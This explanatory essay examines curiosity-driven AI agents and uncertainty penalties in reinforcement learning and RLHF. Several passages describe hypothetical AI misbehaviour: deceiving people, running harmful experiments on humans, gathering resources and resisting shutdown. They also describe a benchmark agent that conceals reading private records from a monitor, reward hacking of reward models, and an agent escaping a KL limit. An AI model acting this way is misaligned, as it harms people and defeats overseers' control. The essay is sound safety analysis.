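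The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe and have not spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether this was the best people could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to. His plan therefore relies on giving the AI a second value that curiosity doesn't supply.

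Patel also objected that even if people are more interesting than rocks, an AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than people. Musk's reply about identical robots doesn't answer this, because the AI could build a million different kinds of robot. A knowledge-seeking agent would keep people only as long as it expected to learn more from them than from whatever it could put in their place. Musk called the outcome a matter of probabilities and said that people would not be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

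Alexander summed up the main objection by noting that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half. It might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations that use fewer resources. It might also be curious about the wrong things. If fingerprints were the least predictable part of a person, the AI could grow fingers in vats and take no interest in human culture.

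These scenarios are deliberately extreme, but the objection doesn't depend on their details. Musk's argument gives an AI a reason to keep a source of information, and people can be one even if they are captive, in pain or very few in number.

Musk also argued that understanding the universe requires an AI to seek the truth, since nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had discovered real physics, and that an AI could respect the laws of physics while lying to people about what it had done. This objection applies to every knowledge term discussed so far, because each measures the agent's own beliefs and none rewards telling others the truth. An information-seeking agent may even have a reason to deceive people, since they often behave differently when they know they are being studied.

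Alexander also thought the plan would be hard to reverse. An owner could order an obedient AI to be curious, see what happens and then order it to stop, but would have no way to stop an AI that was only curious. Alexander admired the aim of understanding the universe and objected only to making it the whole safety strategy.

### When the interest runs out

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, makes a similar prediction but expects the interest to be temporary. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that AIs will be "super interested in us" for as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. He expects them to care much more about other AIs later, and to leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode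 *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that anybody loses interest in things they understand. According to the VoiceRank listing for another interview, he also makes a stronger claim, that superintelligent AIs will want to protect life.

People therefore need some other protection once the AIs have understood them, and Schmidhuber suggests two. He expects AIs to compete mostly with other AIs, because conflict arises between those who want the same things. He also argues that being smarter than a species is no reason to exterminate it. He told BCG, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

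Neither protection comes from curiosity, and both have gaps. People and AIs could want the same land, energy and materials even if they used them for different purposes. Schmidhuber also acknowledged to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. Sunlight is abundant elsewhere, so an AI would have little reason to take Earth's share, but even a slight advantage would be enough reason for an agent that places no value on people.

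An AI's interest in people could protect them for a time and then stop. Suppose that studying people at first yields 100 times as much information per year as the AI could get by using their land and energy for something else, and that this yield halves every decade as the AI learns. After about 66 years, the AI would learn more by using the land and energy for something else. A slower decline would postpone that date, and people might keep producing new things to learn, but they would have to do so fast enough to stay ahead of everything else the AI could study.

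In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study how an AI could judge in advance which data will be worth studying further. They call a subject interesting if past progress on it signals future progress, and prove that expected progress depends exponentially on how recently the last breakthrough occurred. They tested this result on three types of simple universal computer. The result concerns data in general rather than people, but an AI that chose its subjects this way would have little reason to keep studying people if it had learned nothing new from them for a long time.

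### Puzzles of the agent's own making

The progress in that title is compression progress, which Schmidhuber has long proposed as the utility for curious machines. An agent compresses its past observations by finding a shorter description from which it can reconstruct them, and it makes progress when it finds a still shorter one. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces long tables of planetary positions with a short formula. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Schmidhuber called compression progress the principle behind curiosity, art, science, music and humour in the title of his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

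Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded MIRI, objected from the audience that science is not the best way to maximise this utility. An agent could build a machine that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a random secret key, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key. If the stream is a million zeros, the encrypted version looks random and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the agent has the key, which might be 256 bits long, it can store just the key and a short decryption program, saving nearly a million bits. The machine then repeats the process with a new key.

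The agent learns nothing about the world outside the machine, and people have no part in the process. The objection also applies to a bonus for falling prediction error, since a machine that kept producing new, easily learned patterns could occupy the agent indefinitely.

Orseau claimed in the 2013 interview with MIRI that an agent can manipulate its environment to fake reward but not knowledge. If the agent plants something for itself to find, it already knows what it will find, so it learns nothing. Orseau was not completely sure, but thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. The argument works against the delusion box, where the agent chooses what it will see. Yudkowsky's machine is a harder case, because the machine chooses a secret that the agent doesn't know.

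As with the coin lever, whether the machine can satisfy an agent that maximises information gain depends on the agent's world-models. The agent expects to gain nothing if all its models treat the key as random. If they treat the key as a fact to be discovered, the agent expects to gain at most 256 bits per key, because the key determines the rest of the stream. It could get as much from 256 coin tosses, so the encryption adds nothing.

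This reasoning assumes an ideal agent that immediately infers everything that follows from its evidence. A real agent cannot break the encryption, so it can make progress on the stream when it receives the key. If its designers estimated information gain from improvements in a neural network's predictions, the machine might still reward it. Orseau's claim is therefore best supported for the ideal agent.

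Orseau also warned MIRI against defining knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures, because an agent with that goal might jump into a trap like the dark room. Alexander describes a larger version, in which an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system destroys the solar system, because it can be certain about empty space. The AI might also forbid people to have children, because children would make things more complicated.

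Information gain about world-models does not have this flaw. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, each equally likely to be in any of eight places. An agent that wants to be certain about the town's present state faces 3,000 bits of uncertainty, and can remove all of it by emptying the town. An agent that seeks information gain learns nothing from doing so if its world-models already agree on what an empty town looks like, and it loses whatever it could still have learned from the residents.

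### Experiments and resources

In the interview, Orseau argues about whether the agent deceives itself, not about how it would treat people. An agent that does not deceive itself can still be dangerous to everyone else.

Such an agent might experiment on people, because experiments are often more informative than observation. Suppose that people who eat a certain food additive fall ill more often than others. The agent has two equally likely world-models, one in which the additive causes the illness and one in which poverty leads people both to eat the additive and to fall ill. If both models predict the same pattern of illness, the agent can't learn which is right by watching, but it can learn more by feeding the additive to people chosen at random. If 40% of them would fall ill under the first model and 10% under the second, a single subject yields about 0.09 bits of information on average,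 and a few dozen subjects would probably settle the question.

Medical researchers run randomised trials to gain knowledge, but they need consent and try to limit harm. Those restrictions come from values other than knowledge. An agent whose utility is information gain alone would assign no penalty to a subject's illness, and it would avoid killing subjects only while it could still learn from them.

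Another danger is that an agent may try to acquire more energy, instruments and computers because they would help it learn faster. Musk's argument makes this step when it moves from understanding the universe to existing for longer and expanding. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even innocuous-seeming goals can lead an AI agent to protect itself and seek power, because both help with almost any goal.

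Having a limited amount left to learn only partly limits the agent's appetite for resources. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits left to learn and counts each step 0.99 times as much as the one before. At 1 bit per step, all 1,000 bits are worth about 100 to it now. With ten times the equipment, it learns them in 100 steps, and they are worth about 634. The agent would therefore spend up to about 180 steps acquiring the equipment, even if it learned nothing in the meantime. Anyone who wanted to switch it off before it had finished would also threaten nearly all its remaining utility.

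The objections apply differently to the three kinds of reward:

| Possible behaviour | Surprise | Compression progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers random noise to people | Yes | No, since noise stays incompressible | No, if its world-models treat noise as random |
| Makes puzzles for itself and solves them | It has no need to, since plain noise is enough | Yes | Not for an ideal agent whose world-models treat the secrets as random |
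| Loses interest in people it understands | Not while they stay unpredictable, but noise can replace them | Yes | Yes |
| Runs harmful experiments on people | If the results are hard to predict | If the results reveal a pattern | If its world-models disagree about the results |
| Gathers resources and resists shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it has something left to learn |

Information gain does better than the other two on noise and self-made puzzles, which are ways an agent can fail to learn about the world. The last three rows cover what an agent would do if it learned well and valued nothing else, and there information gain protects people little more than the others do. Alexander adds that developers may not be able to choose which of these goals an AI ends up with, or which of the problems. They train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals would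 produce that behaviour in training, so the AI might pass every test of curiosity and later turn out to want random noise.

### Understanding without wanting

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world and answer questions about it without having any goal of its own, including the desire for understanding. Michael Cohen, one of the designers of Mentee, is a coauthor.

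Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it). They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A program that learns to classify images by giving accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers penalized errors about one class twice as heavily. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with no goals and almost no affordances, since it can only calculate probabilities.

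Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, with shorter theories starting out more probable. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, as the knowledge-seeking agents do with their world-models. But Scientist AI does not use the predictions to pick its next observation.

Science needs experiments, however, and someone has to choose them. Bengio and colleagues would train a separate generator to propose experiments, which it samples with a probability that rises with their expected information gain. To teach a network to estimate this gain, the developers repeat three steps:

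1. They sample a candidate experiment.
2. They sample a theory from the posterior.
3. They sample a result that the experiment might have if the theory were true.

They then calculate

log [P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment)]

and train the network to predict it. On average over theories and results, this logarithm is the expected information gain, so Scientist AI ranks experiments by the quantity that KL-KSA maximises.

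Unlike KL-KSA, Scientist AI leaves people to decide whether to run an experiment, and a guardrail screens its proposals first. The guardrail is another instance of Scientist AI. It estimates the probability that a proposal would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and rejects the proposal if that probability is too high. Suppose three experiments would yield 4, 2 and 1 bits of information, and the generator proposes each with probability exactly proportional to its yield. It would propose the 4-bit experiment 57% of the time, while KL-KSA, choosing one experiment, would always run it. If the guardrail finds the 4-bit experiment too dangerous, it rejects it regardless of how much people would learn from it, and only the other two can reach them.

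A generator that sought only information might also propose tampering with the source of that information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such plans from the experiments it may consider, and would have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a hidden goal from one to the next. They also want it to answer some questions as if nobody would ever see the answer, which removes the chance to influence events through its predictions.

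Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. A laboratory that automated the research cycle would come close to doing this. The generator would propose an experiment, robots would run it, the results would change the posterior, and the generator would propose another. The whole loop would then act like a knowledge-seeking agent that looks one experiment ahead, with the guardrail as its main restraint. This short horizon would weaken the incentive to gather resources, because a step that yields equipment but no information scores zero.

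The guardrail has to predict whether experiments will cause harm, but the generator favours experiments whose results are uncertain. A Bayesian guardrail can account for this by giving weight to every theory under which an experiment is dangerous, but only if the world model includes those theories. Bengio and colleagues present the design as a research plan, and note that researchers have so far tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular fields and have yet to show that they work at larger scale.

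### Curiosity in current models

Both Musk's hopes and his critics' fears concern future AI, but researchers have begun to measure curiosity in existing language models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, count it among five "misaligned motives", together with self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI and sycophancy. They define it as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and test it with two sets of questions:

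- **Cognitive curiosity.** The model receives 200 ambiguous requests. Its score is the share to which it responds with a clarifying question.
- **Decision curiosity.** The model answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which it can explore unknown content at some cost to safety. Its score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

The curiosity score is the average of the two and runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk. The 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally scored lower on curiosity than on sycophancy and bias in favour of AI, where many scored around 0.5 or more. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored no higher than 0.3 on curiosity, and Huang and colleagues treated it as well aligned in this respect.

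The average combines two very different behaviours. A model that asked for clarification 60% of the time and never accepted a safety cost would score 0.3, the same as a model that never asked and chose risky exploration 60% of the time. A cautious designer usually wants the model to ask. The delivery robot that avoids breaking a vase by checking with its owner first would still raise its score on the first test.

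The second test comes closer to measuring what an AI would sacrifice for knowledge, but a model might choose to explore for several reasons. It may value the unknown content for its own sake, expect it to help with the task, underestimate the danger, or give the answer it associates with the character in the question. The model also only picks an option and never faces the consequences, so its answer may not match what it would do with real tools.

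Huang and colleagues also placed models in simulated environments where they could act. Five of the 20 scenarios involve curiosity. In one, an agent collecting data from approved web pages comes across a link to private records, and it fails the test if it reads them and conceals this from a monitoring system. The results are hard to interpret as curiosity because the instructions can supply the motive. In the printed example of a scenario about a malware sample, the system prompt instructs the agent to hide a copy before deleting the original. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was following that instruction when it did so, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether it wanted the sample.

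A model's average failure rate across all 20 scenarios had a correlation of 0.84 with its overall risk score. The risk score is the average of the five motive scores multiplied by separate scores for capability and for evading monitoring. Curiosity is only one of the five motives, so the correlation does not show that the curiosity questions predict anything on their own.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good behaviour for all five motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. It fell by the same amount when they left out the examples for curiosity and power-seeking, so curiosity may have contributed little to this model's failures. However, the version trained on all five motives got two passes through its examples and the other version got three, so the extra training on the remaining motives could have made up for the missing ones.

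A sharper test would vary how useful the knowledge is. Researchers could offer a model a sealed file that it could open only by giving up a fixed amount of performance on its task. They would tell it in one version that the file would help with the task, in another that the file was new but useless, and in a third that it held random characters. A model that opened only the helpful file would be valuing information instrumentally. A model that also opened the new but useless file, but not the random one, would be behaving like an agent with a reward for information gain. Researchers could then increase the performance loss to measure how much the model was willing to give up.

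## Penalising uncertainty in trained systems

An exploration bonus becomes a penalty on uncertainty if the agent subtracts it. In the earlier example at step 104, adding the bonuses led the agent to choose lever B, which it had pulled 4 times, over lever A, which it had pulled 100 times. Subtracting the same bonuses gives 0.6 − 0.30 = 0.30 for A and 0.5 − 1.52 = −1.02 for B, so the agent chooses A. It will keep choosing A, because A's penalty shrinks with every pull while B's slowly grows. Even if B's true average reward is 0.9, the agent won't discover this, because it never pulls B again.

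That is a serious fault in an agent that can still gather data. An agent that adds the bonus may overrate B, but it then pulls B, sees the payoffs and corrects its estimate. An agent that must act on data already collected gets no such correction, so a few lucky pulls in the record could commit it permanently to a bad lever. Researchers therefore tend to use the same measure of uncertainty as a bonus when the agent can gather data and as a penalty when it can't. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such penalties "negative bonuses". Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the two cases as duals, in that an exploring agent builds its own coverage of the environment, while an agent with a fixed dataset inherits its coverage and must guard against the gaps.

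However, having only fixed data does not by itself determine whether an agent should reward or penalise uncertainty. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied an agent that receives a fixed number of pulls of each lever and must then pick one. It scores each lever by its average payoff plus α/√n, where *n* is the number of pulls. In the example, α is about 3.05 when uncertainty earns a bonus and −3.05 when it incurs a penalty. They proved that any α within a certain range, whether positive, negative or zero, gives nearly the best possible worst-case loss.

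Subtracting uncertainty and adding it do perform differently on particular datasets. Subtracting works well if the record contains many pulls of at least one good lever, while adding works well if it contains many pulls of all the bad ones, which is harder to satisfy. Suppose five of ten levers, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one pull each. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee is then tighter for subtracting than for adding with a probability of at least 99.6%. Records of competent drivers or doctors should usually favour subtracting, since such people mostly choose good actions. But *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows that if the aim is a low average loss under the agent's prior, subtracting can do far worse than choosing the option with the highest expected payoff.

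### Penalties on a learned world-model

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or a robot's logs. Many methods first train neural networks to predict the result of each action, then train the agent on those predictions. The agent may learn to exploit errors that make an action's result look better than it would be, and its policy then works only where the predictions are wrong.

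Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by changing the reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here *s* is a state, *a* is an action, *u* estimates how wrong the world-model may be about the result, and λ is the weight on *u*. Yu and colleagues prove that if *u* is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real total reward is at least as high as its penalised total inside the world-model.

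The proof can require a very large λ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, λ is 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities then produces a penalty of 0.99, about the largest possible reward for a step. The true error is also unknown in practice, so Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand and estimate *u* from an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task.

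Their estimate also includes noise. Each network predicts the next state as a bell curve, and *u* is the widest spread any of them predicts. In practice the penalty therefore discourages pulling the coin lever, as a reward for predictability does, although the theory requires no penalty where the world-model is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods of this type usually measure disagreement within the ensemble, which would avoid penalising known randomness.

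Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide actions into known and unknown instead. They compare the networks' average predictions f₁, f₂ and so on:

disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the disagreement is below a threshold, the action leads to the state the learned world-model predicts and earns its ordinary reward. Otherwise, it leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives −κ at every step. The coin lever counts as known once the networks predict similar averages for it, while the untried lever counts as unknown.

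MOPO and MOReL treat a brief risk differently. Suppose a robot could gain 10 in reward by crossing one unfamiliar patch of floor to reach a familiar room. Under MOPO, with a penalty of 3 for the patch, the robot crosses. Under MOReL, with κ = 1 and the same discount as before, the penalty for crossing is about 99, so it stays put. Yu and colleagues see being able to take a few risky steps and then return as a possible advantage of MOPO. MOReL in effect treats every unfamiliar action as a trap, which is sensible near a cliff edge but needlessly gives up reward where the floor is safe.

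Kidambi and colleagues calculate how much this caution can reduce performance. With unlimited data from the recorded policy, the remaining loss depends on how soon the best policy would reach situations the data does not cover. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the loss is more than 100 times larger if this happens at step 10 rather than step 500. They also construct environments in which no offline algorithm can do much better, because the dataset lacks the necessary information.

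According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods such as MOPO penalise uncertainty about the next state, while a later method called MOBILE penalises uncertainty about the value the agent will get from there. If an action has several possible results that are all equally good, only the first kind of penalty discourages it. However, MOBILE estimates its penalty from random samples, and the estimates vary a lot. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent can also penalise uncertainty without a world-model, by subtracting a penalty each time it updates its estimate of an action's value.

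### Benchmark results

In an early test, Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run to train a policy that also made it jump. MOPO scored 4,017 on average, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for the same method without the penalty. On a second task, where a simulated ant had to run at an angle, MOPO scored 2,531 and the version without the penalty scored 14. The penalty let the agent go beyond its data while keeping it from relying on the worst predictions.

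On D4RL, a standard benchmark, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Kidambi and colleagues reported that MOReL averaged 64 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 37 for MOPO and 55 for the best method without a world model.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cast doubt on the usual explanation for such results. They replaced the learned world-model with the true one, and all the uncertainty penalties fell to zero, as they should. Under that explanation the agents should have improved, but they failed completely in most environments.

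The cause was the short practice runs. These methods start each run from a recorded state and end it after a few steps to stop prediction errors from building up. The agent can reach some states only at the last step, so it never acts from them and never corrects its estimate of their value. It still uses those estimates to judge earlier actions, and it prefers actions that lead to the most overrated states. In one test, rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to explain the agent's inflated estimates, but the rewards it received stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been suppressing this problem by accident. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty protects an agent from consequences it does not understand.

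Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, go further and drop the penalty. In their first example, an agent chooses between two levers, but its dataset covers only one, which pays out half the time. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stays on that lever whatever the other one pays. An agent that maximises its expected total tries the other lever early in its 100 pulls and then keeps the better one, because it risks a small loss for a much larger possible gain.

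For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues let practice runs continue for hundreds of steps, which reduces the agent's reliance on uncorrected estimates. They still measure disagreement between networks, but only to end a run when it exceeds anything found in the dataset. Their method averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets, while the best penalised method scored 83.6. On six maze datasets it did much worse, with 28.8 against 64.9. They also added a penalty to their own method and varied its weight:

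| Weight of the penalty | 12 movement datasets | 4 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

Results vary widely around the averages. On one dataset of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, while heavy penalties significantly worsened the results on six of eight low-quality datasets. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026), the penalty's weight made no difference on grids where each move always had the same result. But on FrozenLake, a grid game with slippery ice, a large penalty produced a policy worse than random. The data contained few examples of the agent reaching the goal, so the penalty was heaviest on the moves that led there.

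Penalising uncertainty matters most when data are scarce. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares choosing the action with the highest estimated value to subtracting 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate before choosing. With the least data, the subtraction cut from 49% to 23% the share of cases in which the agent chose a fourth action that the data covered poorly. With the most data, it cut that share from 2% to 0.1%, and its average benefit was less than a tenth as large as with the least data.

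A designer would still have to find the right weight, λ. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many researchers tune their settings through repeated trials in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Ni and colleagues did this too. Someone training a controller for a power station could not run such trials, and might set λ far too high or too low.

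Penalties are still widely used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends practice runs at unknown actions much as MOReL does, but without the negative reward. Ni and colleagues' argument applies best where a bad trial does little harm. Their agent has to pull the unrecorded lever to learn about it, and if that lever were a trap, even one pull would do too much harm.

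### Disagreement among reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with the reward itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model. After enough training, the score often keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

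*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and compares three ways to combine their scores. Suppose four of five models give an odd answer 0.5 and the fifth gives it 2.5, while all five give an ordinary answer 0.8:

| Rule | Odd answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 0.58 | 0.80 |

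A single mistaken reward model is enough to make the odd answer score higher on average, while the other two rules give the ordinary answer the higher score. Both of those rules penalise uncertainty about how good an answer is, which is different from uncertainty about what will happen. For example, all five models might be given the same answer and differ only in their predictions of whether people would like it.

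If all five models scored the odd answer 2.5, every rule would also score it 2.5. More generally, each model's score is the true reward plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. The variance measures only how the scores differ from one another, so the shared error cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about ensembles of judges, and notes that judges trained on related data can share the same faults.

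Reward models in an ensemble are often very similar. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), every member starts as a copy of the same pre-trained language model. The members differ only in the random starting weights of their last layer and in the human comparisons they are trained on. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it. Different reward models learned to associate the same features with high reward, and language models exploited those features to produce answers very unlike the training data. Ensembles tend to capture uncertainty about close decisions well but underestimate it far from their training data, where a safety penalty would be needed most.

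Evaluator Ensembles reports that ensembles work especially well when their members already differ before they learn from human preferences. But training many large models takes a lot of memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. Even models with different origins may also learn from people who share a blind spot.

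### Nearness to a base policy

Another common safeguard keeps the language model close to a base policy π₀, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over possible answers *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

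π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward *R*. Suppose the base policy gives a normal answer 99.9% of the time and a strange one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.5 and 1. The strange answer's probability rises to only 0.3% with β = 0.5, but to 13% with β = 0.1 and 96% with β = 0.05. An answer that the base policy would never give stays impossible at any β.

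The KL penalty measures whether an action resembles past behaviour, not whether the agent can predict its result. A factory robot may never have pressed the emergency stop, even though its world-model predicts the result with near certainty. A software agent may have clicked "confirm" thousands of times without knowing what the button does in a new program. The KL penalty discourages the first action and allows the second, whereas an uncertainty penalty would do the reverse. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses both penalties. Its method starts from a reference policy and lowers the estimated value of actions with few samples.

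The KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to a reference model during training, may partly make up for a reward model that doesn't account for its own uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained language models with and without the penalty. They did much better with it when the reward model was ordinary, but better without it when the reward model had been trained to give low scores where it might be wrong.

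The KL penalty is also one-sided, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains, because it discourages answers that the base policy rarely gives but not the loss of answers that it often gives. If the base policy gives ten good answers equally often, dropping nine of them produces a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *ARMOR* also found that a very strong penalty discouraged all changes alike, including useful ones.

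A penalty on average divergence from the original model can also miss rare, extreme errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 1,000 points to an answer whose original probability is one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence and 10 points to the expected reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL penalties do not prevent failure when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

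### A base policy that only predicts people

The strange answer in the earlier example was possible because the base policy gave it a small probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) argue that a base policy trained to predict people will give some probability to bad actions those people would never take.

Suppose a trusted person never disables a safety log, but an imitator that has learned from this person cannot rule it out and gives it a 1% probability. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, but KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the person never would.

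Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the person's past behaviour can be modified by adding a rule that, once some event *E* has happened, the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If *E* has never happened, the data cannot distinguish the modified hypothesis from the original, just as experience could not correct the dogmatic prior.

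The altered hypothesis is less probable only because its program is longer. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the altered hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the original. An agent that switches to maximising reward when *E* occurs then incurs a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it keeps acting. Over a million actions, the penalty per action is almost nothing. The rule is short if *E* and the utility function are both simple to describe, and a utility function that adds up all the rewards is very simple.

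More training data hardly helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward can stay within a modest KL limit. This is dangerous only if such a policy is harmful, for instance because an agent could permanently secure its reward only by taking control of it from people. Cohen and colleagues assume that such a policy is harmful, with support from earlier work. A tight enough limit on total divergence would still prevent the switch to such a policy, but it would also prevent much useful learning.

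In one experiment, the language model Mixtral played both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and a fixed total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The researchers had first tried a constant penalty per token, but either the teacher found a strategy rewarding enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing.

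The agent, acting as a teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence because the conversation had established that pattern. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

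A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to turn behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 into near certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, within a small budget, push an imitator into a simple pattern that the people it imitates would not have shown. It does not test the whole theory, because silence was simple in itself, not because it maximised reward, and neither the imitator nor the training was strong enough for the failure that the theorem describes.

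Their remedy is an imitator that uses the lowest probability given by any of its plausible hypotheses about the person. Suppose three hypotheses give these probabilities:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Disable the log | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the average as its base policy, an agent could make disabling the log almost certain with a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats. With the lowest values, no finite KL budget is enough. Those values sum to only 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the person, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set.

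With this remedy, a penalty based on closeness to a person's behaviour again depends on what the agent knows, because the agent has less freedom wherever its hypotheses disagree. These hypotheses are about what the person would do, not what would happen. To be 99% sure of keeping a true hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, the agent must keep hypotheses with as little as about a hundred-millionth of the total weight, so it may ask for help very often at first. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for large models. Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble a possible step, but hesitate to rely on one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses.

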